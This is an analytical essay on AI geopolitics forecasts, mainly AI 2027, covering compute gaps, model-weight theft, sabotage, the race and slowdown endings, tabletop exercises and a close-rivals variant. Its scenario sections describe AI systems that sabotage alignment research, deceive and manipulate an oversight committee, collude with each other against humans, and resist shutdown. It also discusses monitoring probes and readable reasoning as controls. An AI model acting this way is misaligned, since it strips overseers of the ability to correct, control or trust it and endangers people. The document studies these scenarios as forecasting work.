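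Some of Aschenbrenner's evidence soon became outdated. He cited a best AI score of 43 percent on a set of abstract puzzles on which people averaged 84 percent. ARC Prize, which runs the test, has since verified a score of 98 percent. That does not prove his date right, since solving puzzles is not the same as doing a researcher's job. A later date would weaken the case for emergency measures more than the case for better security, because companies would still be developing secrets worth stealing.

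### What had happened by 2026

Aschenbrenner predicted technology and investment better than politics. By May 2026, according to *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, the leading American companies had not merged, Congress had not provided trillions of dollars, no coalition of democracies had formed to develop AGI, and the US had loosened its export controls. Defence contracts with AI companies were growing, which fits a weaker version of his forecast. The review calls its political verdict provisional. *Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard* (Edison, 2026) marks the government project as "open" because Aschenbrenner gave it until 2028. It also marks AGI by 2027 as open. Edison used AI for much of the research and drafting.

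The forecast about rivals was less accurate. In a footnote, Aschenbrenner expected openly released models to lag a couple of years behind the best models. Edison puts two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 and Qwen 3.7 Max, only three to six months behind. Edison also grades the prediction of a durable US advantage from secret methods as wrong.

The cause of that narrow gap is harder to establish. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* argues that Chinese companies caught up by reading published papers and working out the rest, so tighter security would not have stopped them. Edison thinks the allegations that they also distilled American models are credible. Theft could also have played a part, since successful espionage can go undetected. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) considers it likely that foreign powers have penetrated American AI companies. The 12 to 24 months in which Aschenbrenner expected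 the leak have passed, but the public record cannot show whether he was right.

The reader Nick Laing told Edison that the open models were still far behind and that investors were clearly betting on a lasting advantage for the leaders. He thought the gap was wide enough to keep an arms race urgent. Edison conceded that the verdict was closer than it looked, and would reconsider it if the gap grew beyond about 18 months for two generations of models in a row. But Edison replied that if China can download a nearly equal model a few months later, better security only delays China. By Aschenbrenner's account, a delay of a few months could decide a war during a fast intelligence explosion, but would be far too short for the safety work he wants to do.

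## AI 2027: a six-month lead, a theft and a compute gap

Aschenbrenner argued that American companies would leak their secrets. *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published ten months after his essay, works out month by month how much of their lead would remain, which he did not do. In the story, DeepCent starts about six months behind OpenBrain, steals one of its models, and is two months behind when OpenBrain has to decide whether to stop. The table follows the lead until the autumn of 2027, when the story branches into two endings. All its multipliers are progress multipliers.

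| Date in the story | OpenBrain and its American rivals | DeepCent and China | DeepCent's lag behind OpenBrain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | American rivals are 3–9 months behind OpenBrain | | |
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 gives OpenBrain a multiplier of 1.5 | | |
| Mid-2026 | OpenBrain improves its security to SL3 | China has about 12% of world AI compute and starts to merge its AI research under DeepCent | About 6 months |
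| January 2027 | Agent-2 gives a multiplier of 3 | | |
| February 2027 | OpenBrain has twice DeepCent's compute; US cyberattacks on DeepCent do little damage | China steals Agent-2; 40% of its AI compute is at one hardened site | Close to zero |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 gives a multiplier of 4 | DeepCent works to get Agent-2 running efficiently | |
| June 2027 | Multiplier of 10 | | |
| July 2027 | American rivals release models close to OpenBrain's from January | | |
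| August 2027 | Multiplier of 25; 20% of world compute | Multiplier of 10; 10% of world compute; half OpenBrain's pace | 2 months |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 gives a multiplier of 50 | | 2 months |

The story gives no lag for February. "Close to zero" is an inference from the fact that China then holds OpenBrain's newest model.

The forecasters' own summaries of this path differ. *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on co-author Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, says China steals the weights and "maintains near-parity". *Why America Wins*, AI Futures Project's reply to readers who thought the story underrated China, puts China's lag at three to six months through 2028. That range fits the story before the theft but not the two-month lag after it.

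### Why six months

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a competitor to OpenAI's o1, one month after o1 came out. AI Futures Project thinks China was more than a month behind, because OpenAI had probably worked on o1 for many months and would have had something as good as R1 a few months before it released o1. This reasoning supports a gap of perhaps four or five months, so raising the estimate to six is a judgement.

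The forecasters expect the gap to last because China is short of chips. In the scenario, China has the equivalent of 3 million Nvidia H100 chips by mid-2026, twice as many as a year earlier. Of the 1.5 million it adds, 800,000 come from Huawei chips, 450,000 from smuggled Nvidia chips and 250,000 from legal imports.

China makes up for some of the compute gap by consolidating. At first its companies share only ideas, but by the end of 2026 they also share model weights and divide tasks among their data centres. The group that DeepCent leads uses almost half of the country's AI compute. Most of the rest runs services such as recommendation algorithms or sits in clusters too small and scattered to help. More than 80 percent of new chips go to a single site beside a nuclear power plant. By August 2027 that site holds 60 percent of China's AI compute. AI 2027 says that almost all of the country's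 compute is now devoted to DeepCent, although the figures in its footnote add up to only 75 percent.

Consolidation matters so much because American compute is split among several companies. AI Futures Project estimated that in 2024 the United States had 75 percent of the world's advanced AI chips and China had 15 percent, a ratio of five to one. But Google, probably the best-supplied American company, had only about 15 percent, OpenAI had 5 to 10 percent and DeepSeek had barely 1 percent. If China puts 10 of its 15 percent into one project, and the leading American company has 15 to 20 percent, the ratio between the two projects is at most two to one. The forecasters call their assumptions conservative because under them the US enforces its export controls poorly and hardly merges its projects, while China merges its own quickly and almost completely. If any of this turned out differently,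 America's compute lead would be larger.

The story gives the leading company 20 percent of world compute in August 2027, while AI Futures Project's compute forecast gives it 16 percent from March to August and 18 percent for the rest of the year. The forecast also gives that company the equivalent of 12 million H100s in the third quarter, and the story's footnotes imply about 6 million for DeepCent, so the ratio is still about two to one.

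Later data broadly support the compute forecast. AI Futures Project assumed that China would have 11 percent of the world's AI compute in 2026. The forecasters at Europe 2031 found this plausible because Epoch AI had recently estimated China's share at 11.5 percent, measured by power. The scenario also requires the leading company's share to rise quickly. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* finds that OpenAI and Anthropic seem to be adding compute faster than the overall industry, though there is too little data to establish a firm trend.

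*Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix* objects that the compute forecast's section on production almost ignores China. It argues that Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, a system that connects many chips at high speed, could in principle rival Nvidia's hardware within one to three years, if cost is ignored and everything works. The production section does say little about China, but the story counts Huawei's chips as more than half of China's new compute in the year to mid-2026. AI Futures Project adds that the Huawei system needs about twice the area of processor and memory chips for the same performance and relies on Taiwanese and South Korean parts. The forecasters seem to have been right at least about chip production, since Epoch AI's more recent *Geopolitics of AI* estimated that Huawei would produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps around 1 percent by 2028 if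 it cannot get foreign memory.

A broader objection is that compute does not decide everything. If it did, critics say, DeepSeek would not have become so prominent, and Meta, with far more chips, would have made a better model than Llama 4. AI Futures Project replies that DeepSeek had more chips than people thought. Early reports put the cost of its model at $6 million, but later analysis suggested the company had spent about $1.6 billion, and it had bought many of its chips just before export controls took effect.

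The forecasters also doubt that Chinese talent could make up for missing chips. In their model, AI systems enlarge the pool of researchers a thousandfold, each as good as the best human, but progress speeds up only 25 times because experiments still need compute. They conclude that having two to four times as much human talent would barely matter. This does not quite follow from their numbers. If each doubling of talent brought the same percentage gain, and a thousandfold increase sped up progress 25 times, a fourfold increase would speed it up about 1.9 times, which could nearly cancel a handicap that halved DeepCent's pace. A stronger argument is that AI systems do most of the research by mid-2027 in the story, so the number of human researchers matters much less.

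### One theft, and why China waits

Chinese spies steal algorithmic secrets throughout the story. Stealing model weights is harder, and from mid-2026 China's intelligence agencies expect that they may succeed only once, because OpenBrain would notice and improve its security. China therefore has to choose between stealing Agent-1 immediately and waiting for a better model that it might no longer be able to steal. It waits, and steals Agent-2 in February 2027.

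Dean gives DeepCent a multiplier of 1.5 from its own AI at the end of 2026. If stolen models worked as well for DeepCent as for OpenBrain, stealing the latest Agent-1 would raise that to 2, and stealing Agent-2 would raise it to 3. The gain from Agent-2 is three times as large, so on this measure DeepCent does better to wait for it unless waiting cuts the chance of success by more than two thirds. This comparison leaves out what DeepCent could have done with Agent-1 in the meantime, which would favour acting sooner.

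Dean's security forecast shows how long China could safely wait. It grades the security of weights and secrets separately on RAND's scale. Dean counts an employee as compromised if they have access to a substantial part of the latest secrets and are leaking them to the other side, willingly or under pressure.

| | Dec 2024 | Dec 2025 | Dec 2026 | Apr 2027 | Aug 2027 | Dec 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
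| OpenBrain, weights | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| OpenBrain, secrets | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| DeepCent, weights | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| DeepCent, secrets | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| OpenBrain staff with access to secrets | 1,000 | 1,500 | 2,000 | 300 | 200 | 100 |
| Compromised OpenBrain staff | 5 | 10 | 20 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The theft happens while OpenBrain's weights are at security level 3, which is meant to stop criminals and insiders but not a state. Dean then expects a top-priority government effort to take about 12 months to get from level 3 to level 5. DeepCent improves its security sooner because China has already brought its researchers and chips together and fears American sabotage.

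OpenBrain's secrets stay exposed for longer. Dean assumes that about one employee in 200 is compromised at first, roughly the share of spies among the thousand most important people on the Manhattan Project, and that this rises to one in 100 in 2026. OpenBrain then limits access to far fewer people, partly because AI now does more of the research, and the last Chinese source loses access in August 2027. In Dean's table, OpenBrain's secrets are at level 5 by December 2027, but in his text they reach that level in 2028, after another three to six months of work.

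Dean also polled security specialists at a workshop in Berkeley in November 2024, and 27 people responded. Of these, 21 agreed that a state would most likely steal a frontier model's weights from an American company before 2030, and 17 agreed that no company would reach SL5 for its weights without legal pressure and government help. Fifteen disagreed that a government budget of more than $100 billion could get a whole frontier project to SL5 in under six months.

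In January 2025 a smaller group of about ten people put the chance of at least one spy or coerced person among 200 top researchers at 51 percent for an American government project and 32 percent for a Chinese one. They gave a 47 percent chance that the US government would discover a theft of weights within a month, and a 42 percent chance that a data centre on the scale of OpenAI's Stargate would reach SL5 before 2028. Dean raised the last two estimates because AI progresses faster and the government is more involved in his scenario than the experts may have assumed. The polls support the general claim that a theft is likely this decade, but they provide little evidence on whether it would happen in February 2027. People who attend AI security workshops may also worry about theft more than other specialists do.

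In the story, OpenBrain prevents China from stealing Agent-3 or Agent-4 by closing many of its data centres' fast external connections. Agent-3 is around 10 terabytes, and copying it by the earlier method would now take more than three months. A larger operation could still succeed, but American intelligence agencies are confident they would see China preparing for one.

A reader who commented on the story before publication now doubts that China would steal only once. Companies have moved towards smaller models that owe more of their ability to reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error. A limit on outgoing data protects small models less well than large ones. Distillation might also let a thief capture much of what the later training had added without taking the full weights. The reader now expects that China would have stolen at least the results of Agent-3's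 or Agent-4's later training, and probably the full weights as well. The reader still thinks a single theft is possible, because the takeoff is so short that it leaves time for only a few month-long operations.

### Whether two months adds up

DeepCent catches up with OpenBrain in February by stealing Agent-2, then progresses at half OpenBrain's pace. If OpenBrain progressed at a constant rate, DeepCent would be where OpenBrain was in May by August, three months behind. AI 2027 puts the gap at two months.

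The difference arises because OpenBrain's research accelerates, with its multiplier rising from 3 in February to 25 in August. A smooth exponential curve between those figures gives 4.3 in March and 12 in June, close to the story's 4 and 10. On that curve, OpenBrain does about 62 months' worth of human-pace research in six calendar months, half of it in the last seven weeks. A rival that has done half as much research is therefore only seven weeks behind.

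DeepCent may be moving at less than half OpenBrain's pace. Its multiplier of 10 is 40 percent of OpenBrain's 25, and the true ratio could be lower. Each multiplier compares a project only with its own pace without AI, and DeepCent's researchers would have been slower than OpenBrain's even without AI because they had fewer chips. The table gives DeepCent's lag in August for three possible paces.

| DeepCent's pace, as a share of OpenBrain's | Lag if OpenBrain's pace is constant | Lag if OpenBrain's multiplier rises from 3 to 25 |
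|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.0 months | 1.6 months |
| 40% | 3.6 months | 2.1 months |
| 30% | 4.2 months | 2.7 months |

The story's two-month lead is therefore consistent with its other figures, and fits best with a pace of 40 percent. DeepCent's multiplier also supports a two-month lead, since it is 10 in August and OpenBrain's was 10 in June.

This calculation assumes that DeepCent uses Agent-2 from the day it steals it. But DeepCent needs time to get the model working on a mixture of chips that are harder to connect and program than OpenBrain's. AI Futures Project expects Agent-2 to help solve most of these problems within a month or so. Even if DeepCent made no progress in its first month and then worked at 40 percent of OpenBrain's pace, it would be only about four days further behind in August. The difference is small because OpenBrain does much more research in the summer than in February.

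The same effect makes the two-month lag understate how much research separates the two projects. At 40 percent of OpenBrain's pace, DeepCent has done about 25 months of human-pace research since the theft and OpenBrain about 62, which leaves a gap of 37 months. The earlier example of a two-month lag gave 50 months because it used a multiplier of 25 for both months. DeepCent has cut its lag from about six months to two, but it trails by more research than before the theft.

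### If the theft fails, comes later or happens twice

If OpenBrain had stopped the theft, DeepCent would still have been six months behind in February. OpenBrain's multiplier averaged roughly 2 over the previous six months, so the gap would have been about 12 months of human-pace research. If DeepCent's own AI had then given it an average multiplier of 2 until August, DeepCent would have done those 12 months of research and reached OpenBrain's February position. It would still have been six months behind, but the gap would have grown to 62 months of human-pace research.

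The theft therefore shortens OpenBrain's lead by about four months when it has to decide whether to pause. In the story, OpenBrain's leaders are interested in pausing but fear that DeepCent could overtake them. With a six-month lead, they could spend two or three months on tests and probably still be ahead. How long DeepCent would need to catch up depends on whether its progress would speed up as its models improved.

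How far China trails in August 2027 also depends on when it steals a model. Stealing Agent-2 in February leaves it two months behind. If it had stolen Agent-1 in August 2026 and then worked at 40 percent of OpenBrain's pace, it would have been nearly three months behind. If it had waited until June 2027 and stolen Agent-3, it would have been only about one month behind, because the gap would have had just two months to reopen. But it would have spent the spring without Agent-2, and OpenBrain's security was improving.

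By the same arithmetic, if China stole Agent-2 in February and a version of Agent-3 in June, it would also be about one month behind in August. Stealing Agent-4 in September would bring the lag back to almost nothing just as OpenBrain was considering a pause. The critics who expect more thefts therefore expect a much closer race, even if they accept every other number in the scenario.

### Sabotage

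A leader can also protect its lead by slowing a rival. After the theft, the American president authorises cyberattacks on DeepCent, but they do no serious immediate damage. By then China has moved 40 percent of its AI compute to the site beside the nuclear plant, cut the site off from outside networks and divided up access within it.

Dean estimates that American sabotage reduces DeepCent's multiplier by 3 percent in April 2027, 10 percent in August and 40 percent in December, while Chinese sabotage reduces OpenBrain's by 2, 3 and 5 percent in the same months. A footnote mistakenly applies the 10 percent for August to OpenBrain. Without American sabotage, DeepCent's August multiplier would have been about 11 instead of 10.

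These estimates rest on a comparison of hacking ability. Dean's "hacking horizon" is the length of task an AI completes half the time, measured by how long a top team of five hackers would need. The smaller group of experts thought that if China's AI had a horizon of one day, America's would need a horizon of about 23 days for sabotage to add a month to America's lead within three months. In Dean's forecast, OpenBrain's horizon is 2.5 times DeepCent's at the end of 2026, 4 times in August 2027 and 50 times in December. The failure in February and the later success both fit the experts' estimate.

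Dean tentatively expects defence to have the advantage in 2028, since AI systems can also find and fix weaknesses in their own side's software. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively thought that sabotage would instead favour the attacker, and Dean's own figures move in the attacker's favour throughout 2027. Even so, stronger sabotage would not have changed the lag much by August. If American attacks had further cut DeepCent's pace from 40 to 24 percent of OpenBrain's from February onwards, DeepCent would have been about three months behind in August instead of two.

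Such sabotage could matter more to OpenBrain's choice than the extra month alone, because DeepCent would also take longer to catch up during a pause if the attacks kept working.

### The American rivals

Critics complain that OpenBrain's American competitors more or less disappear from the story. One critic counts over a hundred mentions of OpenBrain, while the only other named company is DeepCent, with repeated reminders of how far behind it is. AI Futures Project says it invented OpenBrain to avoid singling out a real company, and it does give the American competitors a small role. They match Agent-0 in early 2026. In July 2027 they release models close to the one OpenBrain had in January, and they lobby for rules to slow OpenBrain down, but the president already supports OpenBrain. After that they matter mostly as owners of data centres that the government might take over.

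By July 2027 these companies are about six months behind OpenBrain, at least in what they release. That is the middle of the original range of three to nine months, but a six-month lag now represents far more research. At OpenBrain's pace in early 2026, six months of progress equaled about nine months of work at human pace. Between January and July 2027, it equaled more than 40 months.

It is harder to explain why no other American company comes closer to the leader. AI Futures Project's compute forecast uses OpenAI as its example of the leader at the end of 2027, with 20 percent of world compute. It gives Google 16 percent, xAI 12 percent and Anthropic 11 percent for AI development, against 12 percent for China's merged project. The forecasters tell readers who are impressed by China that compute decides the race. If it does, Google should be a stronger competitor than DeepCent. The forecasters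 also believe that secrets leak constantly between American companies through published papers, conversations with released models and the hiring of rivals' researchers. DeepCent overtakes these companies only because it steals Agent-2.

One possible answer is that the first company to use AI to speed up AI research pulls away. OpenBrain specialises in this from the start, and from early 2027 it stops releasing its best models, so rivals can no longer learn from them. But a company with Google's compute could make the same choice a few months later. The variant with close rivals changes this part of the story.

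In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Alexander writes that openly released models are a year or two behind the leading companies' models. Since the intelligence explosion also takes a year or two, open models would be only somewhat better than the best AI of 2025 when the leaders passed human level. If the lag is only three to six months, as Edison estimated, open models would be much stronger at that point, though still far behind in research.

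### Two months as a reason to race

By August both governments know roughly how far ahead the US is. China's leaders expect the gap to grow, because the US has tightened its chip controls and caught their last spy. The more cautious among them want to try again to steal OpenBrain's weights. Others want to move against Taiwan, which still makes more than 80 percent of America's AI chips. China also proposes an arms control treaty but makes no progress with American diplomats. In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander compares China's position to that of a country that learns its enemy will soon have nuclear weapons. If the US is on course to reach superintelligence three months before China, China may consider a step as drastic as bombing American data centres, though Alexander thinks the same pressure could produce a deal.

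In the US, the small lead discourages caution. In September OpenBrain's safety team finds signs that Agent-4 is working against the company and asks to shelve it until they know more. The evidence is circumstantial, and opponents of shelving it argue that DeepCent is just two months behind. By Dean's count the US has had no compromised employee inside DeepCent since May, so the two-month estimate must come from older information or other kinds of intelligence. If the estimate were off by a month, OpenBrain would have one month or three to investigate, instead of two.

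## AI 2027's two endings and the exercises behind them

In AI 2027, a whistleblower leaks the safety team's memo about Agent-4 to the *New York Times* in October 2027. Congress issues subpoenas, and European leaders demand a pause. The White House, which already fears that OpenBrain is becoming too powerful, expands its contract with the company to create an Oversight Committee, where company leaders and government officials manage OpenBrain together. The committee has to decide whether OpenBrain should keep using Agent-4.

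The evidence against Agent-4 is worrying but indirect. Copies of the model do better on some alignment tasks when researchers add random noise to them, as if Agent-4 had been using some of its ability to sabotage that work. Probes of its internal activity pick up thoughts of deception and takeover during unrelated work, but they also give false alarms. The team has also studied deliberately misaligned models and found that its usual methods would not reliably detect or remove the problem. The team could therefore miss misalignment in Agent-4, though this finding does not show that Agent-4 is misaligned.

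The worried researchers tell the committee that years of progress are happening in weeks and that the whole project depends on a model that may be working against it. Their opponents reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that a slowdown would give up America's two-month lead unless the US sabotaged DeepCent, probably with physical attacks, or negotiated a last-minute treaty. The chief executive suggests more safety training and closer monitoring, which would let work continue at almost full speed. The people deciding would also personally lose a lot of power if they slowed the research.

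The committee votes 6–4 to continue in AI 2027's race ending and 6–4 to slow down in its slowdown ending, so two members changing sides would reverse the result. Both endings start from the same lead, but comparing them doesn't cleanly test what a lead makes possible. The forecasters wrote the race ending first, as the most plausible continuation. They then wrote the slowdown ending as the most likely way for people to stay in control from the same starting point, so they chose its later events with that outcome in mind.

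| | Race ending | Slowdown ending |
|---|---|---|
| DeepCent's lag in October 2027 | 2 months | 2 months |
| DeepCent's lag soon afterwards | 3 months in November | None in December |
| OpenBrain's share of world compute | 20% in August, with no merger afterwards | 50% from November |
| Main act of the US government | Refuses China's offer of a pause | Merges the leading American projects |
| Final bargain | 2029, between two misaligned AIs | July 2028, between an aligned American AI and a misaligned Chinese one |
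| Result | AI kills almost everyone in 2030 | A small American committee controls the most powerful AI |

### The race ending

OpenBrain retrains Agent-4 just enough to make the warning signs go away. Agent-4 then designs its successor, Agent-5, to protect Agent-4's interests rather than follow the company's rules. Agent-5 starts work inside OpenBrain in November. It is better at office politics than any group of people, and it arranges for the committee to see reassuring evidence.

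By November DeepCent is three months behind, and the larger lead makes a deal harder to reach. The two-month lead in October had seemed too short to risk on a slowdown, but the lead now seems too valuable to negotiate away. China's leader knows that a sufficiently advanced American AI could bring down his government, and his experts have convinced him that misalignment is a real danger, so he offers unprecedented concessions in return for a pause. OpenBrain's leaders ask the American president why the country should stop when it is winning, and he agrees with them.

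By 2028 Agent-5 is advising most senior American officials. It persuades the US military that China is building terrifying new weapons, while China's AI makes the same case to Beijing about the US. The two systems have secretly agreed to support each other against the humans. In 2029 they propose a peace treaty under which both countries replace their AI with Consensus-1, a system the two AIs design together. It serves the AIs, though both governments believe it will serve their people. In mid-2030 Consensus-1 kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

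In this ending, the US keeps its lead over China throughout, but the lead does not protect Americans because they no longer control the AI that provides it.

### The slowdown ending

In the other ending, OpenBrain cuts off the shared memory that half a million copies of Agent-4 use to communicate, so the copies have to write to each other in English. It also brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers, which gives it five times as much alignment expertise. The researchers ask isolated copies of Agent-4 the same questions, get contradictory answers, and conclude that the model has been hiding research that people could have used to control its successor. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and goes back to older models.

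By November OpenBrain has trained Safer-1, which reasons in plain English so that people can follow its thinking. Safer-1 is still misaligned, but it cannot plot without researchers noticing. It is also much slower, speeding up research 20 times where Agent-4 could speed it up 70 times. OpenBrain last worked at that slower pace around the end of July, so the change of model alone sets it back by more than its two-month lead over DeepCent.

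DeepCent catches up with OpenBrain in December. OpenBrain takes until January 2028 to produce Safer-2, its first model that is both transparent and aligned, and Safer-2 is only as capable as Agent-4 was in October. The safety work takes about three months, one month longer than OpenBrain's lead.

### Compute in place of time

OpenBrain can do this because the government gives it more compute. The White House drew up the plan in August, in case China threatened the American lead. The government would use the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over private industry for national defence, to take the trailing American companies' data centres and give them to OpenBrain. The White House also asked the Pentagon to plan attacks on Chinese data centres as a last resort.

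In the slowdown ending, the president uses the Defense Production Act in November to shut down the advanced AI projects of OpenBrain's five leading American rivals and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain. This raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI compute from 20 to 50 percent. The US has about 70 percent, but AI Futures Project assumes that OpenBrain can't take over the rest because it is too scattered, too hard to secure or already in use for critical services. DeepCent has 10 percent, so OpenBrain goes from having twice as much compute as DeepCent to five times as much.

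Extra compute can replace a lost lead because AI systems now do all the AI research in both countries. Suppose each project's pace were proportional to its compute. Before the merger, DeepCent would work at half OpenBrain's pace, so OpenBrain would need four months to build a two-month lead if the two started even. After the merger, DeepCent would work at a fifth of OpenBrain's pace, and the same lead would take two and a half months.

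In the story, OpenBrain pulls ahead more slowly. In February 2028 its multiplier is 200 and DeepCent's is 150. As with the August multipliers, these figures may understate the difference, because DeepCent has fewer chips. American sabotage also helps OpenBrain by slowing DeepCent about 25 percent in December and 40 percent in February, partly through the precautions it forces China to take.

The merger depends on the agreement of the other companies' leaders, who accept token payments and do not sue, in return for places in the merged project. The enlarged committee has five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials, including the president. It must approve any change to the AI's official goals, and its members can read each other's conversations with the AI. The merger ends the race between American companies but gives at most 20 people control over the most powerful AI. Some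 committee members fantasise about taking over the world. AI Futures Project leaves open whether the committee eventually gives up its power.

OpenBrain has five times as much compute as DeepCent but still feels pressure to hurry. In April 2028 some of its researchers beg for more time to check Safer-4, its first superintelligent model, but the company continues because DeepCent is close behind. China's government cannot slow down without falling further back, so it orders DeepCent to use a quick alignment method, which fails. Both countries consider a joint pause, but neither wants to be seen giving in, and neither trusts the other to keep its word.

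The race for better AI ends with a bargain in July. China's AI secretly tells Safer-4 that it does not care about China and offers to betray the country. Under their deal, Safer-4 gets most of the resources in space and the Chinese AI gets the rest. The US and Chinese governments sign a public treaty that seems to give both almost everything they want but also enforces the secret deal. In 2030, China's AI helps overthrow the Chinese government. A summary of AI 2027 says the US can make a favourable deal because China's AI is less capable and has less compute.

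### Would it work with a smaller lead?

If DeepCent had been two weeks behind in October instead of two months, and had otherwise made the same progress, it would have been about six weeks ahead of OpenBrain at the point where it draws level in the story. How quickly OpenBrain could then catch up would depend on how much faster it worked with the extra compute.

| DeepCent's pace, as a share of OpenBrain's | When this would apply | Time OpenBrain needs to draw level |
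|---|---|---|
| 20% | Pace is proportional to compute after the merger | 11 days |
| 50% | DeepCent keeps its relative pace from August | 6 weeks |
| 75% | The February multipliers measure the projects' actual pace | 4.5 months |
| 100% | The projects have equal compute and equally good AI | Never, unless DeepCent slows down |

The slowdown could therefore work with a two-week lead if compute matters as much as the forecasters believe. But if DeepCent worked at 75 percent of OpenBrain's pace, OpenBrain would not catch up until late April or early May, which would be too late because superintelligence arrives in April in the story. These estimates also assume each project works at a constant pace. DeepCent would probably speed up while it had the better AI, which would make it harder to catch.

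The political obstacle may be larger. A committee that voted 6–4 to slow down with a two-month lead could easily vote the other way with a two-week lead. OpenBrain would also need the merger almost immediately. In the story, the government has about a month to win over the other companies and transfer their compute, and by then DeepCent would be ahead.

A Chinese rival with as much compute as OpenBrain would be even harder to deal with. It would have progressed at about OpenBrain's pace after stealing Agent-2, so OpenBrain might never have gained its two-month lead. If OpenBrain slowed down anyway, it would fall behind and stay behind unless its rival slowed down too. OpenBrain would also have less to bargain with in July, since the two AIs divide resources according to power. The US government could merge an American rival with OpenBrain, but in the variant with close rivals the compute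 goes to a rival company instead.

The forecasters do not recommend the slowdown ending. They think slowing down is the better choice in October, but they disagree with many decisions in both endings. They say the slowdown ending makes "optimistic technical alignment assumptions", and it also relies on luck and on well-meaning people winning power struggles. It starts with the discovery that Agent-4 is scheming, and they think it very plausible that nobody would catch a model like Agent-4 doing so.

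### What the exercises add

About 25 tabletop exercises informed AI 2027. In a tabletop exercise, people play governments, companies and sometimes AI systems, and a facilitator decides what follows from their choices. The forecasters say the exercises forced them to be specific. They could not just assume that a superhuman AI would find a way to win, because someone had to choose its moves. But they do not report how many exercises ended each way, so readers cannot tell whether players often agreed to slow down.

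Another exercise, Intelligence Rising, has a more detailed record. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues describe 43 games they ran between September 2020 and July 2024. Most games had 8 to 12 players, who formed teams representing the US, China and technology companies such as Alphabet and Tencent. At least 39 games included someone who worked in AI development or governance or was training to do so.

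Each turn, a team chooses up to two policy actions and decides where to spend its research effort, without knowing the other teams' choices. It can also keep its own moves secret. The facilitator then works out the results using dice and each team's budget and military, cyber and diplomatic strength. Research leads through four levels to an AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. A team that deploys this AI rolls dice to find out whether it is safe.

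When research was public, the companies almost always raced. Players representing companies told governments that safety mattered and then neglected it themselves. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that no team ever delayed its most advanced AI because of an immediate safety concern, although the facilitator offered that choice in almost every game. This makes the 6–4 vote to slow down look optimistic. However, the games lasted less than five hours on average, a limit a real committee would not face, so a team that waited might never have had another chance to deploy its AI.

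The games give some support to other parts of the story. Teams stole model weights or research secrets in most games, and a late theft could change the race very quickly. In many games, the side in second place attacked the leader to stop it from finishing. In around a third of the most recent games, competition for chips led China to invade Taiwan and seize its chip factories, a step that Chinese hawks only discuss in *AI 2027*.

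Governments also intervened differently in the two countries. The Chinese government and its company usually acted as one, much as China and DeepCent do in the story. American companies more often partnered with their government late, and often kept the final say over whether to deploy the AI. The US government very rarely used the Defense Production Act, which makes *AI 2027*'s quick merger look unusual. The facilitators' rulings partly caused this difference, because an American team that tried to nationalise a company had to pass extra checks representing opposition in Congress or a legal challenge.

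Few games produced an agreement to slow down or to develop the AI jointly, and when one did, at least one team usually broke it in secret. Even so, the facilitators thought that nationalisation plus an international agreement gave players their best chance of success. They also found that players representing China took safety at least as seriously as those representing the US. In the slowdown ending, by contrast, China takes the greater risk because it is behind and short of compute.

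The game Intelligence Rising cannot show whether a two-month lead is enough, because each turn covers about two years (an American election takes place every two turns, which represent four years). If two teams develop the most advanced AI in the same turn, the game treats them as tied, even though one might have been a year ahead. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say several teams often finished together on the last turn, but the length of the turns may explain some of those ties.

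The findings also come mainly from the memories of three facilitators, who helped design the game, ran it and co-wrote the study. They had written standard reports on only 17 of the 43 games. Many players already worried about AI risk. Role-play can reveal moves that a forecaster might have missed, such as a last-minute attack by the losing side, but not how likely a real government would be to make them, because players risk nothing when they start a war.

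The roles organisers assign can also decide the result. One player described two later sessions of AI Futures Project's exercise. In the first, the US government was unusually competent and worried about AI. It led an international agreement to pause, and the humans won easily. In the second, the organisers assigned those traits to China, while the other players behaved as they expected their real counterparts to. The AI won easily, and the player thought China had much less leverage than the US.

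## A version of AI 2027 with rivals one month behind

When OpenBrain's leaders start to doubt Agent-4 in *AI 2027*, no other American company has a model nearly as good. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) describes a version in which American rivals are close behind. Steven Veld wrote it early that year as part of a research training programme, with help from Lifland, Kokotajlo and others at the project. Several American companies were then competing for first place, and Veld wanted to explore what might happen if they still were in 2027.

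In Veld's story, OpenBrain enters 2027 one month ahead of two other fictional American companies, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs. The lead is in how well their AI systems can do AI research. DeepCent is more than six months behind. Veld keeps the dates of *AI 2027*, though he thinks events would go much the same way in 2030 or 2035, because they depend more on how fast the takeoff is than on when it starts.

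The second large change in Veld's story is that Agent-4 resists being shut down. In *AI 2027*'s slowdown ending, Agent-4 does nothing to stop OpenBrain from shutting it down, which Kokotajlo now calls a flaw. The story also makes three smaller changes: alignment is slightly easier, the US government reacts somewhat more competently, and AI systems use more persuasion and manipulation.

### The race to market

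Of the three American companies in early 2027, Elaris sells a reliable personal assistant, NeuroMorph has the best coding model, and OpenBrain has the best automated researcher. OpenBrain gets its one-month lead by using its next model, Agent-2, in its own research. China has spies in all three companies and steals Agent-2, which DeepCent adapts and renames Deep-1.

The companies then make different choices about safety. OpenBrain lets Agent-3 reason in "neuralese", which is more efficient than written text but unreadable to people. NeuroMorph does the same with Neuro-2. Elaris tries neuralese and finds that it makes cheating and other bad behaviour harder to catch. The company values its reputation for reliability, so it has its model, Elara-2, reason in readable text.

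By May all three companies are under pressure to sell their best models. Some executives want more time to fix faults, and would rather use the chips for research than for serving customers. Others argue that a company that reaches the market late will lose the revenue and investment it needs for new data centres. Those in favour of selling win the argument. The new products automate much of software engineering and other remote work, and unemployment jumps.

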